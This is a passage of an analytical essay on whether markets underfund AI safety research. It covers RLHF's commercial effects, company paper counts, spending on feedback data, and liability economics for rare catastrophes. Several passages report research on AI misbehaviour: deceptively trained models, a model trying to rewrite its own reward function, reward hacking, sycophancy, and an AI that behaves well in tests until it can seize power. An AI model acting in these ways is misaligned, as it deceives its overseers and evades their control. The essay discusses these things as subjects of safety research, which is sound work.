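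He also doubted that delay would last. If people don't see how capable their models are, investment grows more slowly at first, then faster once they find out. He thought deliberately keeping AI unhelpful was like opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. He was more worried that safety-motivated people had helped train large language models in the first place. Amodei has since agreed that the scaling work at OpenAI took place within the safety team he started there, partly because the team wanted to forecast AI trends.

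A separate objection is that RLHF hides problems, because a company can train away the bad behaviour people notice without removing its causes. Christiano accepted that some outputs look fine but are bad. He thought companies would otherwise have hidden the same problems with cruder fixes. He also thought RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers, which researchers can study.

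### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought Christiano was badly underestimating the commercial effect. He saw RLHF as roughly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so he thought it had removed a bottleneck that kept language models from becoming successful products. He also disputed that others would have done it soon, because no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline in the year and a half that he counted between the two releases. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

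The gap was in fact almost two and a half years, from June 2020 to November 2022, so other labs had more time to try. DeepMind did publish a paper on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. But Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, co-wrote it, so DeepMind isn't the unrelated lab Habryka was asking for.

Christiano answered that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have done RLHF or something equally good without Christiano. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Habryka wasn't convinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if Christiano had argued that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

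They also disagreed about whether ChatGPT needed RLHF. Christiano thought it succeeded mainly because its chat interface was free and convenient and because few people had noticed how much the underlying models had improved. He thought supervised training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and cited the real but modest differences he saw between two OpenAI models, one tuned with supervised training and the other with RLHF. Habryka thought supervised data would have been much harder to produce and would have given OpenAI less control, including over whether the model said anything controversial. Another participant suggested that RLHF may improve good answers only modestly but do more to prevent bad ones, which matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a product.

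Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious in February 2023 for threatening and insulting its users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that RLHF was the difference between a product that made economic sense and one that didn't. But Sydney also repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. It was also not known for certain how Microsoft had trained it. The case is weak evidence that RLHF was necessary, though it shows how embarrassing a poorly trained chatbot can be.

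Habryka's point about unrelated labs is stronger. If RLHF was so valuable, profit-seeking companies had more than two years to discover this and mostly didn't. Christiano's explanation is that his team was working on it before it mattered commercially, and that others would have developed it once it did. We can't check this, because ChatGPT then showed everybody at once that chatbots could sell. The history supports a weaker form of premise 2, in which developers adopt feedback research quickly after somebody has shown that it is profitable. It gives much less reason to expect them to fund the years of exploratory work beforehand, which in this case began when most researchers thought the idea impractical.

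### How much ChatGPT sped up AI

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of its effect. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. He supposed that this total could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that half of the variation depended on whether products took off. Product success would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that. He found this share plausible for the most successful AI product so far. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after launch, faster growth than they could recall for any consumer internet application.

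Christiano at first thought $10 billion was far too high. He objected that if ChatGPT got that much credit, similar credit for GPT-3, Google's decisions, better chips and everything else would add up to much more than the variation to be explained. He later noticed that this was a mistake, because the variances of independent causes add, and a variance is the square of a typical effect. A hundred causes worth $10 billion each have a total variance of 100 × 10² = 10,000, which corresponds to a typical swing of only $100 billion. Once he saw how broadly Habryka was counting investment, he was probably happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5%.

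Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about the effect of the money. Christiano estimated that an increase of this size in total investment would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI about as capable as people in every area) by one or two weeks, or less than one week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for everything else, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected much of the new money to go directly towards AGI, which he guessed made it three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made a race between Google and Microsoft much worse.

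The multiplier explains a good part of the gap. Applying it to Christiano's one or two weeks gives 3 to 10 weeks, before counting any race effects. But nobody had measured the multiplier, and Habryka described his guess as hugely uncertain.

These figures concern the release of ChatGPT, not the harm done by RLHF research. To estimate that harm, we first have to take the share of the effect due to RLHF. With Habryka's figures, that share is at least 4 to 8 weeks, while Christiano would put it close to zero because he thought supervised training would have done nearly as well. We then have to estimate how much later RLHF would have arrived without safety-motivated researchers. If another team would have had it ready by the same date, the safety-motivated researchers caused none of the delay or acceleration.

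### Why the benefit and the harm shrink together

Suppose safety-motivated work brought RLHF forward by T months, and each of those months brought b in safety benefits and c in harm from faster AI progress. The net effect is (b − c)T. If developers were about to do the work anyway, T is close to zero, and so are both the benefit and the harm. Anyone who argues that others would soon have done the work therefore can't also credit the research with the whole benefit, as a defender might, or blame it for ChatGPT, as a critic might.

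Habryka complained about something similar. He recalled people telling him in earlier conversations that their RLHF work mattered because it might well not happen otherwise. He also remembered Christiano thinking that RLHF was unlikely to be a commercial bottleneck, because if it were, more people focused on capabilities would already be working on it. Habryka admitted that he might be misremembering. Christiano said he had always expected RLHF to happen and had wanted it to happen sooner so he could start on the next problem.

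That position is consistent if the safety benefit starts before the commercial one. Suppose safety researchers have RLHF ready in month 0, developers would otherwise have it in month 30, and products start to need it in month 24. Researchers get 30 extra months to study it, but the products arrive only 6 months earlier. If an extra month of research does b good and a month of faster AI progress does c harm, the net effect is 30b − 6c, which can be positive even if c is larger than b.

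This only works if researchers can use the extra months, and Christiano's account casts doubt on that. Most of the follow-up work he had planned didn't succeed with models up to the size of GPT-3. He had expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results on fairly small models, and he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He thought the most compelling argument against his impact was that safety researchers could have waited for others to do RLHF and worked in the meantime on methods that suit small models.

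If the models in the example are too small for follow-up work until month 20, researchers gain only 10 useful months and the net effect is 10b − 6c. If Habryka is also right that developers were further behind, and they would have taken until month 42, researchers gain 22 useful months and products arrive 18 months sooner, so the net effect is 22b − 18c. The ratio of useful months to harmful ones falls from about 1.7 to 1.2. The longer developers would have taken without safety-motivated work, the more the verdict depends on whether b is larger than c, which can't be settled by working out who else would have done the work.

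### From RLHF to scalable oversight

Few people now defend ordinary RLHF as a neglected field. In 2022, one participant in a discussion of AI takeover already thought safety-focused people shouldn't spend much more time on refinements such as using less human feedback. The participant cited OpenAI's work on AI-written critiques as a sign that researchers were moving on. In 2023, Christiano still liked straightforward improvements to RLHF, but he said that progress on RLHF isn't automatically progress on alignment. The research that most excited him included training systems to answer correctly when people can't easily judge the results, and preventing failures too rare to appear in the training data.

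Some people extend the five-premise argument to scalable oversight research too. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* starts from the view that developers should build only systems whose work people feel competent to judge, and so shouldn't try to build an AI chief executive. On that view, scalable oversight looks mostly like capabilities research. One reply was that systems clever enough to run a company are dangerous whatever job people give them. If developers keep building cleverer systems but can train them only on measurable results, the systems will learn to manipulate the measurements. It would then be better to stop building larger models than to give up research on overseeing them.

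The post concedes that someone else may do the research anyway, but advises extreme caution in using this as an excuse. At some point a field's norms may be unsettled enough for one person's choice to influence others, and that point may differ between types of research.

A commenter on the same post argued that once it becomes tractable to train models beyond human level, companies that want to maximise profit will make it a top priority, so safety researchers don't need to work on it now. The commenter would make an exception for supervision tied to specific human values, such as judging what is good for people's wellbeing. The prediction may well be right, but it covers only what companies will do after the problem becomes tractable. Safety-motivated researchers were largely responsible for getting RLHF to that stage.

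## What AI developers actually fund and publish

If the argument for leaving the training signal to developers is right, companies should do plenty of research on feedback and very little on rare catastrophes. Their papers and purchases are a partial test of this. Delaney and colleagues counted papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024.

The review covered research on making new AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. It excluded related work, such as protecting models from theft. The reviewers searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, and found 80 papers that a company had either published on its site or employed the first author of. They used each paper's title and abstract to place it in the best fit of 11 categories, which came from research agendas and conversations with experts.

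Delaney and colleagues also assessed the incentives from reputation, regulation and usefulness for each category, in words rather than scores. The last column below summarizes their comments on usefulness.

| Category | Papers | Share | Does it make products more useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Yes for RLHF, not yet for debate |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Indirectly, by helping developers understand models |
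| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% | Yes, by allowing higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Perhaps, through lessons about capabilities |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | No, and it may make them less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Yes, significantly |
| Safety by design (alternatives to deep learning) | 2 | 3% | Unlikely in the near future |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Only by allowing wider use |
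| Model organisms (models built to show a fault) | 1 | 1% | Very little |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% | Yes, as AI agents spread |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | 0% | Only by allowing wider use |

Feedback research has the most papers, as the argument predicts, but commercial usefulness explains the rest of the ranking poorly. Honesty has only three papers, even though more honest models would make fewer false statements and could open up new markets. Interpretability has 19, although its benefits to products are indirect. Anthropic wrote 12 of those, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this focus better than any incentive shared by all three companies.

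It's also hard to say how much of this work is catastrophe avoidance. Safety evaluations, power-seeking and model organisms account for 13 papers, or 16% of the total. Adding interpretability and robustness brings the count to 42, which is just over half the total and more than the count for feedback. The larger count is too high, because robustness includes work on preventing chatbot output that would embarrass the company. Even by the smaller count, companies publish some research on catastrophes, but neither count measures the quality of that research.

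### RLHF and debate in one category

The methods in the feedback category have very different commercial prospects. RLHF makes a product more helpful. It also protects the company's reputation by making offensive replies less common, and it may reduce outputs that regulators prohibit. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a closely related method, has similar advantages and needs less human labour. In one version, constitutional AI, a model judges outputs against a written list of principles.

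Debate has none of these immediate benefits, and neither does iterated distillation and amplification. A person first works with many copies of a moderately capable AI system that they already trust. This team should do better than the person alone, so developers train a new system to imitate the whole team. The person then repeats the process with copies of the new system. If each round preserves the person's intentions, the result could be a very capable system that still does what people want, but developers can't sell the early rounds as a better chatbot.

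Delaney and colleagues therefore expect companies to concentrate on the methods that are nearly ready. The 39% figure combines these with the speculative methods. If, say, five of the 31 papers were about speculative methods, those methods would account for 6% of all the papers, not much more than power-seeking. A funder who saw only the total would conclude that companies had the whole field covered.

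AI developers also do some speculative safety research. In 2023, OpenAI researchers tested what happens when a weak language model supervises a much more capable one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems that surpass them. The work had no obvious use in a product at the time. OpenAI has since disbanded its Superalignment team, which it had set up to work on such problems. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues thought it unclear whether the company would continue the team's research on using AI to assist safety work.

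### Missing papers and doubtful labels

Companies don't publish all their research. They may withhold a method because it would help competitors or attackers, or because writing a paper takes time. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay private, since it can reveal how to defeat a model's safeguards. Companies probably also withhold feedback methods that give their products an advantage. A count of papers may therefore understate how much they do of the research that the market rewards most.

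When the results appeared on an online forum, a reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability work said that the dataset missed about half of it. A coauthor of the study replied that both searches had missed those papers because their titles lacked the right keywords and the company's website didn't link to them. The coauthor declined to add them by hand because that would treat the companies inconsistently. The study also counted some of Anthropic's regular research updates as papers but not similar posts from DeepMind, because it followed each company's own view of what a paper is.

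These omissions probably don't change the ranking. Anthropic wrote 12 of the 19 interpretability papers, so DeepMind wrote at most seven. Adding another seven would raise interpretability from 24% to 30% and lower feedback from 39% to 36%. The labels may matter more, because the same reader thought the feedback category was broad enough to include almost any paper that covered further training of a model and mentioned aligning it. Such research can make a model more obedient without helping anyone judge its answers more accurately.

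Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. A paper that took two people a month counts the same as one that took twenty people a year and a lot of computing power. Another participant in the forum discussion pointed out that the companies had published a tiny number of papers compared with everyone else over the same period. Someone replied that paper counts weren't a good basis for comparison, but still thought that safety research outside the companies was competitive with research inside them. An estimate of neglectedness has to include research both inside and outside the companies.

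### Did model organisms stay neglected?

Based on their analysis of incentives, Delaney and colleagues tentatively predicted that three categories would remain unattractive to companies: safety by design, the safety of interacting AI systems, and model organisms of misalignment. The last takes its name from biology, where researchers study mice when experiments on people would be too difficult or risky. An AI researcher might train a small model to be deceptive, then check whether standard safety training removes the deception. In one such experiment, published in 2024, the training generally failed to remove it.

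A company might avoid this work for several reasons. Customers don't benefit from it, and headlines about a deliberately deceptive model could alarm them. The results might encourage regulators to act. They could also create a legal problem, because a company that has demonstrated how its products might fail is more likely to look negligent if they do. A commenter objected that the effect on regulation depends on what researchers find, since difficulty producing a deceptive model would be evidence that alignment is easier than feared.

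Companies have nevertheless kept publishing such work. In March 2025, Anthropic described a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective so that four teams could try to discover it, and three of them did. A few months later, OpenAI reported that models it had trained on bad answers in one narrow area, such as incorrect health advice, also misbehaved in unrelated areas.

Delaney and colleagues had allowed that Anthropic's researchers, who pioneered model organisms, might continue that work even against their company's incentives, but they made no such exception for OpenAI. The forecast therefore looks too pessimistic, although two examples are too few to show whether the category's share has risen much above 1%. Relabelling a single paper would also double the category, and the study notes that one experiment it discusses under power-seeking, in which a model tried to rewrite its own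 reward function, overlaps with model organisms.

The more general problem is that the forecast was about incentives, and companies may act against them. Perhaps the incentives were as weak as Delaney and colleagues thought, but safety-motivated staff did the work anyway. In that case, the analysis of incentives was correct but a poor guide to what companies would publish.

Their forecast for control research has a different weakness. Control means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is trying to act against its developer's wishes, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check its code for hidden flaws. The three companies had no papers in this category, but Delaney and colleagues saw no particular conflict between control and commercial incentives, so they expected the companies to do more if outsiders showed that it was promising. A commenter asked why control wasn't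 on the list of neglected categories, given that companies seemed to have few reasons to pursue it. The question is fair, because a lack of conflict doesn't give companies a reason to fund the work. If companies do adopt control after others have demonstrated it, its history will be much the same as that of RLHF.

### A larger count with a different complaint

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors from five companies (the same three companies plus Meta and Microsoft) or six American universities. They kept the roughly half whose titles or abstracts contained words such as "safety", "evaluation" or "trust". They then used a language model to filter these down to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from companies.

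Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half a paper. Counted this way, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each have far more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities.

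A language model also sorted the safety papers into eight categories. Most of the companies' papers concerned alignment or testing and evaluation, and Strauss and colleagues argue that research in both areas focuses too much on models in the laboratory. They searched separately for papers on high-risk uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, false statements and copyright. Only 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers (67) matched, compared with 6% of the universities' (217).

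The search terms for behavioural risks are the most relevant to the training signal. They included sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), persuasion and addictive features. Only six of the companies' papers matched, which is surprisingly few given that sycophancy and reward hacking both arise when a training signal rewards the wrong thing. But the search would have missed any paper that described the same problem in different words.

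Strauss and colleagues think companies have a reason to avoid these subjects, because careful research on a product already in use could expose them to lawsuits or put customers off. That would be a market failure involving everyday products rather than rare catastrophes. The low number of papers doesn't prove it, because companies monitor their products and revise their models in response, and they have little reason to publish the details. Strauss and colleagues also found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be withholding research for competitive reasons.

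Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities both to profit and to what they call "x-risk" ideology, a concern with unlikely but potentially catastrophic events that they see as the shared origin of alignment and evaluation research. In their view, companies give rare catastrophes too much attention compared with harms that people are suffering now. This is nearly the reverse of premise 4. Both claims can be true, since a company might do more research on catastrophes than its customers want and still do much less than the risk warrants. Strauss and colleagues support their explanation with the history of the field and didn't measure anyone's motives.

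Strauss and colleagues' categories also don't fit the question of who should work on the training signal. The alignment category covers making systems helpful as well as preventing deception and power-seeking, so a paper on making a chatbot more popular could be counted with one on preventing a takeover. The dataset leaves out system cards, the reports that companies release with new models, where they now publish many of their tests for dangerous behaviour. It also lacks the final version of the InstructGPT paper, which Strauss and colleagues say has about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for everything they counted from OpenAI.

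### Spending on human data and training environments

Spending is a clearer measure of demand. Developers buy much of their feedback from companies that recruit experts to write and grade answers, such as Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Handshake's AI-training business reached gross revenue of nearly $1 billion a year in 2026, up from $550 million in January and no more than $10 million a year earlier.

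Others are of similar size. The data-labelling company Surge reported $1.2 billion in revenue in one year, according to the technology site Dataconomy. Mercor, which supplies experts in fields such as medicine, law and banking, had reached $450 million a year in revenue when it raised money in October 2025, according to the investment research publisher Contrary Research.

OpenAI's spending plans are consistent with this. The news site ForkLog reports that the company planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on experts and training environments, and $8 billion by 2030, which implies growth of roughly 50% a year. A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a sales database, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. The score is a training signal, whether it comes from a person, another model or a simple automatic check.

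TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* repeated a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the following year, a report that Barber and Denain's *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* dates to September 2025. But Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic was spending only tens of millions a year with outside suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Both could be right, since Anthropic may have spent less than it discussed, or built most of its environments itself, as an investor quoted by TechCrunch says all the big developers are doing.

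Some of this money buys help with tasks that are hard to judge. Developers now pay lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade the kind of specialised answers that InstructGPT's contractors generally skipped. About a fifth of the contractors at Labelbox, another supplier, earn more than $90 an hour, and ForkLog reports that the best experts are expected to earn $150 to $250 soon. Companies wouldn't pay these rates if customers didn't care whether the answers were right. So there is a market for judgement up to the level of a good professional, though not necessarily beyond it.

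Developers also want scores that models can't cheat. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups, newer AI labs and leading developers, and found that reward hacking was a top concern. Preventing it takes many rounds of revision. Developers therefore have a narrow commercial incentive to fix one of the main faults in a training signal, at least where the customer would notice it.

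These purchases suggest that developers want accurate feedback, but they are much weaker evidence that developers fund research on it. A company that hires a thousand doctors to grade medical answers will probably get a better medical model, but it won't learn how to supervise a model on questions the doctors can't answer. Counting the whole $1 billion as R in the neglectedness formula would therefore make research on hard-to-check tasks look far more crowded than it is.

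### What can't be added or compared

Adding these figures together could count the same money twice. If OpenAI buys $100 million of data from Surge, that amount is in both OpenAI's spending and Surge's revenue. The figures also measure different things. Handshake's is an annualised rate, which extrapolates from a recent period to a whole year. It is also gross, so it presumably includes payments to contractors. OpenAI's figure is a plan, and Surge's covers a completed year.

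Suppliers' revenue figures also combine spending for different purposes. Contrary Research says that Mercor's customers use its experts for RLHF, supervised training, evaluation, writing grading criteria and building environments. A doctor who tests whether a model would help someone make a pathogen may work through the same supplier as one who grades ordinary medical advice. Total revenue therefore doesn't show how much is spent on safety, and not all of it is spending on the training signal.

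Spending on safety teams is even harder to measure, because any total depends on who counts as a member. Delaney and colleagues note that safety research and capabilities research have no clear boundary. The salary of an engineer who stops a reward model from favouring flattery could appear in either budget, as could the computing power for the engineer's experiments, which may cost more.

Outside funding is sometimes easier to identify. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funder of ambitious research, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour. OpenAI planned to spend more than ten times as much on feedback in 2025 alone. This compares a research programme with mostly routine purchases, so it doesn't show that safeguards are ten times as neglected.

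The programme shows why companies' papers alone can't establish that a research area is neglected. Safety by design had only two company papers, and Delaney and colleagues expect companies to keep finding it unattractive. But they also point out that government money will bring one branch of it a lot of attention anyway. Another donor would have to ask what the programme leaves undone.

### Safety work that the market didn't ask for

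Companies sometimes fund research for reasons other than market demand, so we couldn't infer demand even from a complete list of what they fund. In an online discussion of why companies pay for interpretability, one participant guessed that the direct commercial case accounts for less than half of the funding for company staff who work on preventing an AI takeover. The participant was drawing on personal experience and on what such teams tend to work on, and gave no figures.

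The guess also covers only the narrow commercial incentive. The same participant thought companies also fund these teams to satisfy employees who care about safety, recruit from the AI safety community and reduce the burden of regulation. These reasons all belong to the broad commercial incentive, so the guess doesn't imply that companies pay for most of this work out of conscience.

Others in the discussion saw more commercial value in interpretability. One argued that it teaches skills that companies need for ordinary AI engineering, so companies are happy to sponsor junior researchers who may later move to product work. The first participant doubted that this was a motive at Google DeepMind but found it plausible for junior hiring at Anthropic. Another thought that interpretability methods were still too expensive to be a good commercial investment.

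Commercial pressure can also change what safety-motivated staff work on. The first participant thought that many of them drift towards work that helps the product, sometimes knowingly, because such work gets more support. They may also come to overestimate how much it does for safety. The participant was sympathetic to the view that much of the safety work inside companies exists for commercial reasons and hardly affects the risk of a takeover. A large safety team could therefore do less catastrophe-avoidance research than its name suggests, even if everyone on it joined to prevent catastrophes.

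Anthropic's legal structure makes its motives especially hard to infer. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against those of people the company's conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives the company room to fund research that loses money, but the filing doesn't specify how much. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the filing plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. That could reflect the company's true priorities, or it could be what any company would write to attract investors.

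A company's reasons for funding safety research matter more for predicting future research than for counting what exists now. Suppose a company employs 40 people to work on preventing AI takeover, and could justify 15 of them by their value to products. All 40 count towards the field's current resources, since their results are equally useful whatever the company's motive. But if the company's leaders change, or investors demand higher profits, the other 25 jobs depend on reputation, recruitment and regulation. An outside funder who assumes the market will sustain all 40 jobs might stop funding the field just before most of its staff leave.

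The same reasoning applies to feedback. Expert graders will probably keep their contracts as long as their work improves products people pay for. A small team working on debate may exist because a few managers think it matters, but its papers would look just as much like evidence of commercial demand.

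## Why markets underprovide protection against rare catastrophes

Premise 4 (that rare catastrophes put no comparable pressure on developers) is easier to defend if it means that AI companies spend far less on preventing catastrophes than the risk warrants. It can't mean that they ignore the subject, because they publish research on it. Companies can be expected to underspend because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders, and a company can't lose more than it owns. Failures that have never happened also don't produce complaints to learn from, and when one company slows down to be careful, its competitors gain.

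A hypothetical example shows how much more a safeguard could be worth to society than to the firm paying for it. Suppose a firm's AI systems have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would cost the world $50 trillion. The firm is worth $500 billion, and a safeguard that costs $2 billion a year would halve the chance. The safeguard would save society 0.05% of $50 trillion, or $25 billion a year in expectation, which is more than 12 times its cost. But the firm's owners can lose only their $500 billion, so it would save them just 0.05% of that, or $0.25 billion a year, and a firm that cared only about profit would not buy it.

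### Harm to outsiders

Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates this with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars for a possible brake fault. Drivers will pay for brakes that protect them, but such a fault can also hurt pedestrians, who have no say in which car a stranger buys. A major AI disaster could likewise hurt many people who never bought anything from the company responsible, including some not yet born, who can't sue the company or buy from a competitor.

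Customers don't solve this problem even if they worry about catastrophes. In the invented example, the safeguard is worth about $3 a year to each of the world's 8 billion people and costs about 25 cents per person. But a customer who pays extra to a careful firm gets the same protection as someone who doesn't, so each customer does best by buying the cheaper product and hoping others will pay.

The largest disasters would also hurt the company and its customers. Askell and colleagues expect companies to take some account of this, though perhaps not enough. In the example, including harm to employees changes the calculation very little. If the catastrophe would kill all 5,000 of the company's employees, and each life is valued at $10 million, a figure that US agencies use for safety policy, then halving the chance of catastrophe is worth another $25 million a year, or just over 1% of the safeguard's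 cost.

Economists have used the same $10 million to estimate how much society as a whole should spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats the economy as one person who can either consume income or use it to reduce a one-off risk of extinction. At the best level of spending,

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v,

where s is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, δ is the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. At $10 million, an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. If δ is 1% and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

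Jones's full model recommends spending much more, at 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade in the main case and 8.1% on average across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions. Both figures exclude the value of future generations. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount is far above current spending and at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

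In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount is zero, because the risk is tiny or money hardly reduces it. The main case assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove. If it would remove only a fifth, the best amount in the model is still 7.2% of GDP, but if it would remove only a tenth, the best amount is zero. It is hard to see what evidence could distinguish a fifth from a tenth.

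Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a future with risky AI to one in which people make AI safe by permanently giving up a fixed share of consumption each year. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10%, even using risk estimates as low as those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which are at the bottom of the expert range. They call current underinvestment colossal. Their estimate assumes that money can buy safety, which is harder to establish. It still helps explain why markets underprovide protection, since no company could justify spending on this scale to its shareholders.

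### Liability and insurance

Courts could correct this underprovision by making firms pay for the harm they cause, but only if the firms have the money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

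Shavell's model makes this precise. Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident, L the harm and y the firm's assets. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible, which means adding care until the last dollar of it prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm:

−p′(x)L = 1.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes, whether or not it was careful. If the firm is indifferent to risk, it minimises x + p(x)y instead and stops adding care when −p′(x)y = 1. It takes the amount of care that would be right if the accident did only y of harm, and if y is small enough, it takes no care at all. The firm in the invented example therefore takes only as much care as a $500 billion accident would justify. The firm would have to be worth $4 trillion before a $2 billion safeguard paid for itself.

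The gap is smaller under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires the safeguard, a firm that adopts it escapes all liability, even for the accidents that still happen. Adopting it then saves the firm 0.1% of $500 billion, or $0.5 billion, which is twice as much as before but only a quarter of the safeguard's cost. The court would also have to know what level of care is adequate, which the technology's developers disagree about.

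Firms in this position have little reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for the whole $50 trillion would be $50 billion a year, and 99% of it would pay for losses that the firm could not cover itself. Governments can make insurance compulsory. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) argues that this tends to improve incentives if insurers can observe how careful a firm is, but weakens them if insurers can't. If the insurer can verify the safeguard, it can cut the premium from $50 billion to $25 billion, and the firm will spend $2 billion on the safeguard. Otherwise, the premium is the same with or without the safeguard, and a fully insured firm gains nothing from it.

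Shavell's earlier paper suggests that insurers can check for a physical safety device more easily than they can judge how well a nuclear operator trains its staff. Making sure that an AI model has no dangerous tendencies seems closer to judging staff training.

It isn't clear that anyone could sell enough insurance. Anthropic's share prospectus warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Full cover may not be necessary. In the invented example, $3.5 trillion of compulsory cover would be enough, because adding the firm's own $500 billion brings the total to $4 trillion, and 0.05% of that is $2 billion. But that is still an enormous policy. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed the prospectus,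 enough to pay for about a quarter of 1% of a $50 trillion catastrophe.

Askell and colleagues point out that courts can hold a company liable for an accident only if the legal system still works afterward and the law has kept up with the technology.

### Failures with and without precursors

Companies discover many faults through customer complaints. For faults that have never appeared, they have to rely on tests, and some kinds of failure are hard to test for. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* uses car safety as a contrast. Crash tests predict real crashes fairly well, a steering fault will probably appear on quiet roads first, and the worst case tends to be a handful of accidents followed by a recall. But if an AI system would seize power given the chance, and is capable enough, it might behave well in every test where people could still shut it down.

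Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a safeguard works. If a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding one for 20 years is about 98%. A safeguard that halves the annual risk raises that to about 99%. A manager who cancelled the safeguard would therefore almost certainly go an entire career without the decision looking like a mistake.

By contrast, when an AI agent deletes a customer's database, the customer notices at once, complains and may switch to another supplier. The company therefore learns about the fault and has a narrow commercial incentive to fix it. If the same carelessness could one day destroy a hospital network's records, fixing the small failures also reduces the chance of the large one.

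Reputation affects firms' incentives mainly through these small failures, or precursors. Delaney and colleagues expect a reputation for safety to attract customers and staff, and they cite surveys in which most respondents worry about risks from AI. A catastrophe that bankrupts a firm also destroys its reputation, but the $500 billion already included the value of that reputation.

Now suppose the weakness behind the catastrophe also has a 20% chance each year of causing a scandal that costs the firm 5% of its value, or $25 billion. The expected loss from scandals is then $5 billion a year. If the safeguard halves that as well, it saves the firm $2.5 billion a year and pays for itself even if the firm ignores the catastrophe.

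Commercial pressure to avoid frequent scandals protects against a rare catastrophe only if the firm has no cheaper way to avoid the scandals. If a $0.5 billion fix would prevent as many scandals as the full safeguard but do nothing about the catastrophe, the firm would choose the fix, because it would gain $2 billion a year from it and only $0.75 billion from the safeguard. A rule that makes an agent ask before deleting files could be such a fix, if the agent would still do anything else that helped it finish the task.

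### Slowing down alone

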